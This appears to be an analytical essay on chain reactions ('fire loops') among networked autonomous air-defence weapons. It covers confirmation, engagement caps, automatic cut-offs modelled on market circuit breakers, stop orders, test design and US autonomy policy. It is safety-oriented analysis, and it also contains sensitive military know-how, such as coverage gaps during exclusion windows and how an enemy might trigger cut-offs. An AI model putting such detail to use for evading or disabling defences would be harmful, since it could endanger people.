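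Some defences cannot wait two seconds for confirmation. The Goalkeeper gun, for example, already needs most of the time available to engage a fast missile. Confirmation also rejects some real threats. If the second source misses one missile in twenty, the system will fire late or not at all at those missiles.

Different errors need different kinds of confirmation. A second radar, in another place and on another frequency, can confirm that an object exists. That would catch a false track caused by interference, as in Scharre's account of the F/A-18 shootdown. But the second radar would detect debris just as well as the first, because debris is a real object, so for debris the check has to establish what the object is.

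The U.S. Army's general air defence manual, *FM 3-01* (2020; a newer edition dates from August 2025), describes two ways of identifying a target. Positive identification uses the target's own characteristics, such as its appearance or its IFF reply. Procedural identification uses agreed rules about who flies where, at what height and when. The two methods complement each other well for aircraft, because a friendly drone with broken IFF equipment may still be in its assigned corridor at its assigned time. A fragment has no IFF and follows no flight plan, so neither method will mark it as friendly.

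Confirmation fails when both sources make the same mistakes. If each source mislabels 10% of fragments and their errors are independent, both will mislabel the same fragment 1% of the time. If recordings of known debris show that this happens 8% of the time, the second source adds very little. Nobody would notice this in normal operation, because the two sources would appear to agree.

### Ignoring objects that friendly fire has produced

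Having each system report its launches to the others is a more direct remedy for debris. B's software can then calculate where A's interceptor and its fragments should be, and not engage any track that begins there within a set time. The C-RAM system's "do not engage" sectors around friendly aircraft work on a similar principle. If the exclusion covers 80% of the tracks that would otherwise provoke a shot, each effect drops from 0.6 to 0.12. R for the three systems is then 0.24, and one error leads to a total of about 1.3 engagements.

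Sharing launch data works only if every system takes part. In the example, ship C is not on the data network, so it neither sends nor receives launch data. The effects between A and B fall to 0.12, but those to and from the ship stay at 0.6. R is 0.91, and the expected total is still 10 engagements after a first error by either battery and 13 after a first error by the ship.

The exclusion leaves a temporary gap in the defence at the place where something has just exploded. If the gap lasts 20 seconds, a missile flying at 300 metres per second can travel six kilometres in that time. Software could keep the gap small by ignoring only tracks that slow down and fall as fragments do, but it might then also ignore mortar rounds, because they fall too.

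The crew can tell that an exclusion is too small when the system fires at fragments just outside the boundary or just after the exclusion expires. An exclusion that is too large is more dangerous, because the first sign may be an explosion on the base. The crew should therefore be able to view ignored tracks, and an alarm should sound if one keeps heading towards something they protect. A false launch report from A would also make B ignore objects it should engage.

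### A cap on engagements

A cap lets each system carry out a fixed number of engagements before a person has to renew its authority to fire. With a cap of two, three systems can make at most six mistaken engagements, whatever R is. Without a cap, the chains in the example that keep growing average about 90 engagements in the first 20 seconds. A cap does not change R or the reaction interval until a system reaches it. Unlike other mechanisms, it works even if nobody recognises that the shots are mistakes.

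A cap also limits defense against a real attack. If ten missiles arrive and three systems are capped at two engagements each, the systems engage six, and the other four get through unless someone renews the authority in time. A cap of five per system would cover this raid but permit 15 mistaken engagements. The right cap depends on how many targets are likely to arrive in a real attack before a person can respond, and on how many missiles the system normally fires at each.

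A cap on engagements doesn't prevent accidents that involve no more engagements than the cap allows. A cap of two would not have prevented either of Patriot's shootdowns in 2003, nor the two missiles that the USS Gettysburg fired at friendly jets in 2024. The total number of engagements allowed also rises with the number of systems, so ten systems with a cap of two each could carry out 20 mistaken engagements. A single shared cap of six would avoid this, but it needs a reliable network, and one faulty system could use up the whole allowance.

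The most likely failure is that supervisors start renewing out of habit. A supervisor whose screen seems to show an attack has every reason to renew, and if all three supervisors renew once, the limit of six becomes 12. Records in which supervisors almost always renew within a second or two are a warning that the cap no longer works as a check. The cap can also fail if its counter resets to zero when the software restarts.

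### Automatic cut-offs

An automatic cut-off shortens stop time by suspending firing without waiting for a person, because a machine can count shots much faster than a supervisor can understand them. In the example, stopping all three systems after 4 seconds instead of 20 reduces the expected number of engagements from 32 to 3.6.

The simplest trigger for a cut-off is a high rate of fire, such as more than four engagements within ten seconds. A large real attack also produces a high rate of fire, so this cut-off is most likely to disarm a base when it most needs its defences. Counting each system's shots separately can also miss a chain. If each counter trips only at the fourth shot, three systems can fire nine times between them without tripping any.

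A cluster of unexplained targets is a more specific trigger. A surveillance radar may have tracked a real missile for some time, while the false targets in a fire loop first appear inside the defended airspace, near a recent explosion and with no reported launch. But radar may also detect a low-flying cruise missile or small drone only when it is close, so this trigger will sometimes be wrong too.

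If loops are rare, even a good trigger can be wrong most of the times it goes off. Suppose it detects 95% of loops and goes off by mistake in 2% of real attacks, and that there is one loop for every 100 real attacks. For every 100 real attacks and one loop, the cut-off will operate about three times, about two of them during real attacks. Crews who have lost their defences in the middle of an attack will want to disable it. A cut-off has already failed in practice if it often operates in exercises with simulated raids, or if somebody has quietly switched it off.

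An enemy could also benefit from triggering a cut-off. This is a reason to keep the exact trigger conditions secret and to test whether an enemy could create them, but secrecy makes it harder for allies to check how their own systems would respond.

The best evidence on how automatic cut-offs work in practice comes from financial exchanges. In a 2015 Defense One article, Scharre used their "circuit breakers" as a model for weapons, though he wanted people to interrupt the weapons.

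### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Staff of two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the flash crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). News about Greek debt had unsettled traders all day. By 2:30 p.m. the value of waiting offers to buy the E-mini stock-index future had fallen 55% since the morning. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and finished in 20 minutes. The company had needed more than five hours for an earlier sale of the same size, when it used a mixture of people and programs that took account of price and time.

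High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon began reselling them. Their trading increased the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although other buyers had arguably not yet absorbed the contracts it had already sold. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, these traders traded over 27,000 contracts, passing the same positions back and forth, and bought only about 200 more than they sold. The E-mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

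At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's automatic Stop Logic mechanism paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) puts the total fall at 5.1% over 13 minutes and the recovery at 6.4% over the next 23.

The fund's program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts when the pause began, and it sold the rest by about 2:51 p.m., while the price was rising. The order that had started the trouble therefore continued after the pause. The pause seems to have interrupted the programs' reactions to one another long enough for buyers to return. Nobody can establish from this one event what would have happened without the pause, but the timing is evidence that it helped.

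The causes are disputed. Waddell & Reed, which the press identified as the seller, believed that it was one of about 250 firms trading the E-mini during the fall, and that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, it also argued that the price had risen during its trade. The price did rise during the later part of the trade, but the earlier part coincided with the fall. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, told the SEC that its markets had "functioned properly". Both companies had an interest in these conclusions. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by selling ahead of slower participants as buyers disappeared.

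The same order could have had a much smaller effect on a calmer day, and for weapons that matters more than who was to blame. The sale corresponds to the first error in a fire loop, and the state of the market and the other programs determined how far it spread.

Automatic pauses that many trading firms had built into their own programs helped cause a second crisis, this time in individual shares. When prices fell beyond preset limits at about 2:45 p.m., the programs stopped and people had to decide whether to continue. They wondered whether their data was wrong or a catastrophe had happened that they had not heard about. Some firms offered to trade less or on worse terms, and a significant number withdrew. Some shares had hardly any buyers or sellers left, and trades went through at prices as low as one cent and as high as $100,000. The regulators' staff concluded that many firms withdrawing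 at once can cause a crisis, even though one firm's withdrawal may not matter much.

Partial stops at exchanges had a similar weakness. In its own account of the day, CME Group says the New York Stock Exchange restricted trading in several shares, including the consulting firm Accenture's, while other exchanges carried on. Orders moved to those exchanges, where there may have been fewer buyers. More than two minutes after the E-mini had resumed trading, Accenture shares traded at one cent.

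### More than 1,000 halts on 24 August 2015

After the flash crash, regulators introduced automatic halts for individual shares. At first, trading in a share stopped for five minutes if its price changed by 10% within five minutes. According to the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*, the commission approved a replacement in May 2012 called "Limit Up-Limit Down", which blocks trades after large, sudden price moves.

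On 24 August 2015, amid fears about the Chinese economy, these rules halted trading 1,278 times. The halts mostly affected exchange-traded funds, which own many shares but trade like a single share. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* explains that safeguards against a crash kept nearly half of the shares these funds held from trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened. Without those share prices, it was difficult to judge what a fund was worth. Fund prices plunged and set off the halts, so one safeguard had helped to trigger another.

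The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* attributes all the halts to 327 exchange-traded products, while InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* attributes more than 80% of them to such products. Either way, these products halted at least three times each on average, which means many halts ended before the conditions that caused them did.

The cut-off for the whole market, which pauses all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, failed to trigger. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) found that the published index had fallen by only 5.2%, while a large fund that tracks the same 500 companies had fallen by 7.8%. The index was partly based on out-of-date prices, because it used the previous Friday's closing price for each New York share that had not yet opened. Differences in when and how the exchanges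 responded made matters worse, according to Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016).

In an air defence network, a shared cut-off that receives firing reports late may have counted only two shots when six have been fired. If a battery that stops firing also switches off its radar, neighbouring batteries lose tracks that could have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft. A cut-off is safer if it stops the launchers but leaves the sensors and data links on.

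### What carries over from markets to weapons

When the Chicago exchange paused, nobody could trade the E-mini there, including the sellers. When an air defence pauses, the attacker can continue. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, which is most of the distance over which the Goalkeeper could engage it. The market example is therefore good evidence that a pause can break a chain of automated reactions, but it doesn't show that an air defence can pause safely.

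Exchanges can also undo some of the damage. After the flash crash, they cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices 60% or more away from those at 2:40 p.m. Nobody can undo a weapon's hit, so a cut-off for weapons has to act earlier to be equally useful.

The length of a pause would have to suit the link. Five seconds was enough for buyers to return to the E-mini, although FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of a committee that advised the regulators warned it might be too short after important news. Even without air resistance, debris needs about 14 seconds to fall from one kilometre and about 32 from five, so many of the same fragments would still be in the air if a defence resumed after five seconds. A raised alert can last for hours, so unless somebody lowers it, R will be as high after the pause as before.

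Kirilenko and colleagues recommend that exchanges follow short pauses with a coordinated reopening, so that traders do not all rush back at once. Weapon crews could restart their systems in a similar way, by deleting tracks that began near recent explosions, returning to the normal firing rules and then switching the systems on one at a time. In the example, a system running alone cannot continue the chain, so its first shots would give the crew some information about whether the attack is real.

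It helped in Chicago that all trading in the E-mini passed through one exchange, which could stop it with one mechanism. Air defence often lacks this advantage. Systems from several services or countries may have no common point of control, which makes them more like the separate stock exchanges, where the stops worked badly.

### Stopping some systems or all of them

A partial stop may halt firing by one system, in one sector or at one class of target, while the rest of the defence keeps working. It does not always end a chain, but it can bring R below 1, as switching off the ship's gun does in the example.

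If somebody switches off the gun four seconds after the first error, the chain dies out after an expected six or seven engagements in total. That is more than the 3.6 expected with a full stop at the same moment, but far fewer than the 32 expected if a full stop takes 20 seconds to agree on.

A partial stop is also easier to justify when the supervisor isn't sure. With the ten-to-one ratio of harms assumed earlier, a full stop made sense only if the shots were at least 91% likely to be mistakes. If a partial stop gives up a third of the defence's value and prevents 80% of the mistaken fire, the threshold drops to about 81%, which is still high, but a supervisor might become that confident several shots earlier.

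A partial stop would probably weaken the defence least if it depended on how each track was detected. The systems could keep firing at tracks that surveillance radars have followed from a distance, but require a person's approval to fire at small objects that have just appeared nearby. This preserves the defence against attacks detected early and slows the reaction to debris.

A partial stop fails if the chain continues by another route, as the orders for Accenture shares did. An air defence network that automatically reassigns targets may hand A's targets to B when A stops, so the mistaken engagement goes ahead from another launcher. The stop must therefore cancel A's suspect targets as well as A's authority to fire. If the remaining systems don't slow down within a few reaction intervals, the partial stop has failed and the crew should stop everything.

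### Hold fire and cease fire

Armed forces already have standard orders for stopping air defence fire. The U.S. Army's short-range air defence manual, *FM 3-01.44* (2022), defines two that sound alike but differ in what happens to missiles in flight.

| Order | New shots | Missiles already in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | The unit stops firing | The unit must keep them from intercepting, if technically possible |
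| Cease fire, or cease engagement | The unit stops the firing sequence against a designated target, but may keep tracking it | They may continue and intercept |

Hold fire is an emergency order, used mainly to protect friendly or neutral aircraft. Cease fire normally keeps two weapons from engaging the same track. Under the Army's definition, cease fire lets a missile already in flight continue to its target, so calling "cease fire" to protect a friendly aircraft won't stop a missile already heading for it.

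The scope of "hold fire" is less clear. The Army's definition does not restrict it to one target, but the U.S. Navy's *Multiservice Tactical Brevity Codes* defines it as an order to stop firing on a designated target and to destroy any missiles in flight. In a fire loop, nearly every shot has a new target, so a crew that obeys an order covering only the last target may still fire at the next fragment. The order needs to specify all targets and reach every system that might react. Destroying an interceptor in flight also produces debris, which could trigger a neighbouring system that hasn't stopped firing.

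Commanders can also change the weapons control status, which sets general conditions for firing in an area. Under "weapons free", units may engage any target they have not positively identified as friendly. This rule is dangerous when there is debris, because debris can never be positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, units may engage only targets identified as hostile, so a mistaken shot requires the classifier to wrongly label a target as hostile. Returning to stricter rules after an alert could therefore bring R back below 1.

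"Weapons hold", the strictest status, permits fire only in self-defence or on an order from a proper higher authority. A battery under weapons hold may still fire if it classifies a falling fragment as a rocket heading for its own position, because the right of self-defence applies under every status. The crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 also believed they were the target.

In the American system, fire control officers sit with senior air defence commanders and have a combined air picture and links to the battalions below. They are better placed than the crew of a single battery to notice that each new target appears where a neighbour has just fired. But they generally do not control individual engagements by C-RAM or by the Avenger, a vehicle that carries short-range missiles. *FM 3-01* explains that these weapons' targets leave no time to wait for authorisation, so the authority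 to fire rests at the lowest level the rules allow. A stop order may therefore have to reach many small teams separately.

An order to stop firing shortens the stop time only if it arrives and the crew understands it. It cannot shorten the time people need to notice the problem, which is often longer. The first signs of failure are a missing acknowledgement or a shot after the order, so each unit should confirm that it has stopped and report what has happened to its missiles in flight. An order about one friendly aircraft reduces the defence very little, while a full stop removes all defence within range.

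### When contact fails or software does not obey

The Army's manual also covers a fire unit that loses all voice and data links to higher headquarters. The unit switches to autonomous operations, which here means that its crew keeps defending by default and makes its own decisions under the latest published rules of engagement. This is sensible against an enemy who jams communications, because the enemy could easily stop the unit from firing if it ceased fire whenever it lost contact.

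The default is less suitable during a fire loop, because if contact fails just after a commander has relaxed the rules, the unit keeps the relaxed rules and no one can send it a hold-fire order. As a compromise, the unit could automatically switch to stricter rules, such as requiring its own crew to approve each shot. An unmanned weapon has no crew, so its designer must choose in advance between the risk of it not firing when it should and the risk of it continuing to fire by mistake. A weapon's owner can discover a wrong default by cutting the communication links in an exercise and comparing what the weapon does with what its operators expected.

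Self-deactivation, another preset limit, disables the weapon after a fixed time unless somebody renews its permission to operate. This limits the stop time, but often very loosely. With a reaction interval of two seconds, a ten-minute timer allows 300 generations, or fewer if the ammunition runs out first. A ten-second timer would allow only five, but somebody would have to renew it six times a minute. The mechanism is much better suited to loitering munitions such as the Harpy, which can otherwise search for hours, although it wastes some munitions that would have found a real target just after the deadline. If the mechanism fails, a weapon may attack after the deadline, or an air defence battery may be unexpectedly off when a raid begins.

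The last mechanism stops the weapon without going through its targeting software. Scharre wrote in 2015 that a software "kill switch" works only if communications function and the weapon still responds to commands. A separate switch that cuts power to the firing circuit works even if the weapon no longer responds to commands, and connecting the switch by a direct cable removes most of the dependence on communications. Kayser and Pletsch write that older air defence guns such as the Goalkeeper and Phalanx have caused less concern partly because the user is beside the weapon. A remote weapon needs a second radio channel with protection against false commands, which may slightly increase the stop time.

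Whether the two stop channels fail independently matters more than how reliable each one is. If the normal stop command and the separate switch each fail once in 20 attempts, for unrelated reasons, both will fail together once in 400. If they share an antenna or a power supply, both may fail together close to once in 20.

A separate stop switch affects neither R nor the reaction interval, and it doesn't weaken the defence unless it is activated, whether deliberately, by accident or by an enemy. Because the switch normally sits unused, it can be broken for years without anyone noticing, whereas a broken targeting radar is obvious within minutes. The crew can check the switch at the start of each shift by pressing it and measuring whether the firing circuit has lost power, since an indicator light may show only that the command was sent.

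## Testing systems together and deciding whether to approve them

Finding out whether several weapons will set each other off takes far longer than checking a stop switch, which a crew can do in a few seconds. This is because some of the links between the weapons appear only when the systems run together, and looking for those links with live ammunition would be reckless. Testers can start with single systems and work up to the full set, adding real equipment late. There is no standard test sequence for fire loops, but ordinary engineering practice suggests one with five steps.

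### From one system to the full set

| Step | What testers inject | What they measure | What should halt the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each system alone | Recorded debris, interceptors and decoys; friendly aircraft with and without working IFF; real threats | How often and how quickly the system would fire at each | Too many shots at harmless objects, or a shot that the logs cannot explain |
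| Pairs | One forced mistaken engagement, by each system in turn | Further engagements by the other system, and the reaction interval | Effects strong enough to put R for the full set above its limit |
| Full set in simulation | Thousands of first errors in varied weather, traffic and alert states | Chain lengths, and R in each alert state | A plausible range for R that reaches 1, or a simulation that cannot reproduce the pair results |
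| Real hardware, simulated targets | The same scenarios in real time, with overloaded and broken data links | Delays, lost messages and stop time | A chain that the simulation did not predict, or a late stop |
| Live trial, firing disabled | Real aircraft, drones and wreckage, plus simulated interceptors | What each system would have fired at, and how the crews react | A decision to fire at a friendly object, or power in the firing circuit after a stop |

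Testers should set the limits before the first trial, when nobody yet knows which system will exceed them. They can derive the limits from the matrix of effects between systems. If an army wants R for three identical systems to be no higher than 0.8, a mistaken engagement by one system may cause at most 0.4 further engagements at each of the others. If each hit leaves three fragments in view of a neighbouring radar, and that radar's system fires at every fragment it classifies as a rocket, its classifier may mistake at most 13% of fragments for rockets. A classifier that mislabels 16 of 200 recorded fragments (8%) would pass, because the 95% upper bound on its true error rate is about 12%.

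An ordinary acceptance test for an air defence weapon measures how many real threats it stops. A test for fire loops must also include objects that are not threats, such as the wreckage and chaff that set off the guns of USS El Paso and USS Jarrett. It still needs real threats, because otherwise a supplier could pass by making the weapon less likely to fire at anything small.

For the pair tests, system A can "fire" at an empty point in the sky while the testers feed system B simulated data for the interceptor and fragments that a real shot would have produced. Then they swap the roles. The logs must link each shot to the track that triggered it.

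The simulation of the full set should run the weapons' actual software, because a simplified copy may leave out the rule that causes a fire loop. Even a simulation that reproduces the pair results includes only the links its builders knew about. If nobody modelled interference between radars, ten thousand clean runs do not test for it.

Next, the testers feed simulated radar signals to real processors, receivers and data links. Engineers call this "hardware in the loop", a term unrelated to fire loops. Its main benefit is realistic timing. In a software-only simulation, A's launch report may reach B instantly, but on an overloaded data link it may arrive three seconds late, after B has mistaken A's interceptor for an enemy missile and fired.

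For the live trials, technicians physically interrupt the firing circuits. This makes the trial safe but breaks most of the links under test, because a launcher that doesn't fire produces no interceptor and no debris. A chain would therefore usually end at the first decision to fire, even in a set with a high R, making the set look safer than it is. To prevent this, a test computer has to add the missing interceptor and fragments to the other systems' radar data when the weapon would have fired. A range crew could also shoot down a target drone with a separate weapon, so that every system under test has some real wreckage to classify.

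### Testing the stop mechanisms

A stop mechanism that works on a quiet network may fail during a chain, when every system is sending tracks and firing reports. Testers can reproduce the worst conditions with real hardware and simulated targets:

- Cut the data link just before somebody orders a stop, and in other runs just after.
- Let the order through but block the acknowledgement, and see whether the commander notices and repeats it.
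- Fill the network with several times the expected number of tracks.
- Restart one system in the middle of a chain, and check whether its count of engagements resets to zero.
- Disable the normal stop command and rely on the separate switch.

In each run, testers measure the time from the stop order to the last shot and record what happens to munitions already in flight. The slowest runs matter more than the average. Suppose 19 stops out of 20 take 4 seconds and one takes 60, so the average is 6.8 seconds. If R is 1.2 and the reaction interval is 2 seconds, a 6.8-second stop would allow about five expected engagements. The 60-second stop would allow about 1,400 if ammunition were unlimited, which raises the average across all 20 stops to about 74 expected engagements. Readers of a test report that gives only the average stop time would therefore greatly underestimate the danger.

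Testers can repeat such tests many times on machines but not on crews, because a supervisor who has faced one surprise false engagement will expect the next. Each crew therefore provides about one realistic measurement of how long people take to notice and react. Even if twenty crews all stopped in time, that result would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 14%. Testing more crews would help, as would unannounced trials spread over several months.

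### What a clean record proves

If each run has a probability p of failing, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, which is close to 3/n for large n. So 3,000 clean runs support a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000, because a higher rate would produce that many clean runs in a row less than 5% of the time.

An error rate of 1 in 1,000 per observation may still be far too high, because systems that make two million observations of friendly aircraft could then produce up to 2,000 first errors. To support a rate of one in a million, testers need three million error-free observations. They can collect that many by replaying recordings through the classifier, but not by flying aircraft past it.

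A single failure in 3,000 runs raises the bound to about 1 in 630, and testers would need about 4,700 runs in total, with no second failure, to get back to 1 in 1,000. If they fix the fault, the count strictly starts again, because the earlier runs tested different software. They can't just strike the failed run from the record and report the rest as clean, though they may be tempted to.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If testers replay 30 recordings 100 times each with slight variations, they have 3,000 runs but perhaps little more evidence than 30 runs would provide, and for 30 runs the calculation gives 3/30, or 10%. The runs must also resemble operations. Tests without a failure in dry weather do not show that the systems are safe in rain, and no set of runs can include an opponent's real system.

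### How many trials it takes to see a chain grow

A set with R above 1 can pass several tests in a row by luck, because many chains die out before they grow. The probability q that a chain dies out follows from a short argument. The chain ends only if every further engagement that the first one causes starts a chain that also ends. With k further engagements, the chance of that is qᵏ. If k follows a Poisson distribution with mean R, averaging over all values of k gives

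q = e^(R(q − 1)).

For R = 1.2, the smallest solution is about 0.69, so about 69% of chains die out by themselves, as in the three-system example. The chance that eight triggered chains all die out is 0.69⁸, or about 5%, so testers need eight trials for about a 95% chance of seeing at least one grow.

| R | Chance that a first error starts a growing chain | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing one |
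|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 9% | 31 |
| 1.1 | 18% | 16 |
| 1.2 | 31% | 8 |
| 1.5 | 58% | 4 |
| 2 | 80% | 2 |

Eight trials without a growing chain are only weak evidence that R is below 1. If R were 1.1, the chains in all eight trials would still die out about 21% of the time.

Testers also need a rule for deciding that a chain is growing. At R = 1.2, only about 4% of the chains that eventually die out reach 30 engagements first, so 30 would be a reasonable cut-off. The simulated launchers need unlimited ammunition, because three launchers with eight missiles each would run out after 24 engagements, and testers could mistake that for a chain that died out by itself.

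Counting the engagements that each shot directly provokes is usually more efficient than waiting for long chains. Suppose testers trigger 100 first errors in a set of three identical systems and record 80 further engagements provoked directly by those errors. The estimate of R is 0.8 and the 95% upper bound is about 0.96, so the result supports an R below 1. With 90 further engagements instead of 80, the bound would be about 1.07, and the testers would need more trials. This method also depends on the logs.

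### Why pair tests and old results fall short

Every pair of systems can pass while the full set fails, as in the three-system example. Pair results are still useful if testers enter them in the matrix instead of treating each as a pass.

The matrix misses effects that occur only with three or more systems. For example, a battery's rules may let it fire at an uncertain track once two neighbours have labelled the track hostile. A pair test includes only one neighbour, so it never triggers that rule. Testers cannot try every combination, because ten systems form 45 pairs and 968 larger groups. A practical choice is to simulate the full set and every set with one system removed, since a network that reassigns targets may behave differently after a loss.

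A software update to just one system can invalidate the test results. Suppose each effect is 0.4 and R is 0.8. The supplier of B then releases a classifier that catches more real rockets but also mistakes twice as many fragments for rockets. The effects of A and C on B double to 0.8, and R rises to 1.02. The supplier's own tests could still show a clear improvement.

Whoever maintains the matrix therefore needs to know about every update, including those from other services. The Pentagon is making updates more frequent. Its software instruction of September 2026 calls for automated pipelines that continuously build and deliver new versions and are connected to operational evaluations, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a person must also review and approve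 AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Automated testing suits this problem well because a pipeline can replay thousands of recorded scenarios overnight. But a pipeline that tests only B's software would approve the new classifier in the example. To catch the problem, it would have to run B's new software together with the current software of A and C.

### Published trials with several autonomous systems

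In a trial in October 2016, three American F/A-18s released 103 small autonomous Perdix drones over China Lake, California. The drones had no leader, shared decisions and adjusted their formation when others joined or dropped out. They were unarmed, so the trial could test whether a group stays coordinated, but not whether one drone's shot would trigger another's.

In the AlphaDogfight trials of August 2020, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, programs from eight teams fought simulated air battles. The winner, from the company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil. The programs reacted to one another's attacks, but each fight was one against one. The only other aircraft was always an enemy, so no program had to tell a friend from a threat.

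Neither trial tested for fire loops. A suitable test would need at least three armed systems (real or simulated), friendly and harmless objects among the targets, and a deliberate first error. Armed forces may have run tests like this without publishing them.

### The American rules: Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on these weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. Its purposes include minimising the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot.

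Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt to it. The weapon must also complete its engagements within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. Operators need clear feedback on what the system is doing and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

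These limits are sensible, but a fire loop could stay within them. In the example of the two bases, A and B could each fire at a fragment inside their permitted areas and finish within seconds, so each engagement would meet the limits on time and area while the chain continued.

The directive's testing section also calls for analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that arises from interactions and that nobody designed. A fire loop would be a clear example. The policy section, however, treats each weapon as a separate system and doesn't mention testing it alongside other autonomous weapons. It refers to MIL-STD-882E for system safety, but that standard's hazard analysis for combined systems is optional. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a broader definition that would treat the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Tests could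 then also include shared tracks and command posts.

### Senior review and its exceptions

Under the directive, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before its first use in the field. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

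Many defensive weapons are exempt from review by senior officials, including operator-supervised weapons that protect a staffed base or a crewed vehicle or ship against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select objects and not people. The exemptions explicitly cover networked defence. Weapons of this kind are the most likely both to be exempt and to take part in a fire loop between neighbours. The two batteries and the ship's gun in the example would probably all qualify. Ordinary approval and testing rules would still apply, and somebody would have to document why each weapon was exempt.

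An approved weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside the original approval. This list doesn't mention a new neighbouring battery, and although an official could count one as a change in the environment, the wording doesn't make that obvious. The armed services must also monitor whether changes to the design or environment call for more testing.

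Officials can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", as Human Rights Watch (2023) notes in its criticism of the directive. It cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet required the review. A later Lawfare article found no evidence that this had changed. Secret reviews may have taken place since then, but no one can judge from the public record how strict the process is. Congress has since enacted a provision on notification of waivers under the directive, listed in AGORA as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

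### Changes ordered in 2026

The 2023 text may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The January 2023 text was still the latest public version in early December, although an unpublished update may exist. The law firm Crowell & Moring suggests in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the order could lead to a major change in policy on autonomous weapons.

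Annual review could help because the officials in charge could add tests of combined systems without waiting a decade. The order's stated aims are to keep up with AI and to adopt it in ways that respect the chain of command, but the relevant clause doesn't mention interactions between weapons.

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, points towards more autonomy. Bloomberg reporters reviewed it, and NDTV published their account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine envisages AI that starts actions while people monitor it, and allows that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

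### Who would do the testing

Directive 3000.09 gives a large role to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office judges whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. The office oversees standards for testing autonomous weapons, including tests of later changes, and approves test plans for the largest programmes. On 28 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere. The armed services still run their own tests, but no single service has to look for a fire loop between an Army battery and a Navy ship. An office above the services is the natural place to catch one.

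Staffing is thin elsewhere too. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The division that helps teach the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, an army would rely on monitoring after deployment to learn that a set of systems no longer behaves as it did in tests.

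Hegseth has also told the department to approve counter-drone weapons faster. His memorandum of 28 September 2026 requires approvers to use test results from other services, weigh the risk of delay and grant interim approvals where testing indicates a low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). According to the Pentagon's release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*, services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

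There are strong reasons to approve counter-drone weapons quickly, since a base without them is exposed every day that approval takes. Repeating identical tests in each service also occupies people who could be testing something new. The memorandum's effect on fire loops depends largely on what counts as a material change. If a second battery arrives nearby, the first battery's hardware, software and task stay the same, yet R may have doubled. The memorandum would do little harm if approvers treated the arrival of a neighbouring system as a material change. They have grounds to do so, because the memorandum does not permit compromises on the safety of the public or service members.

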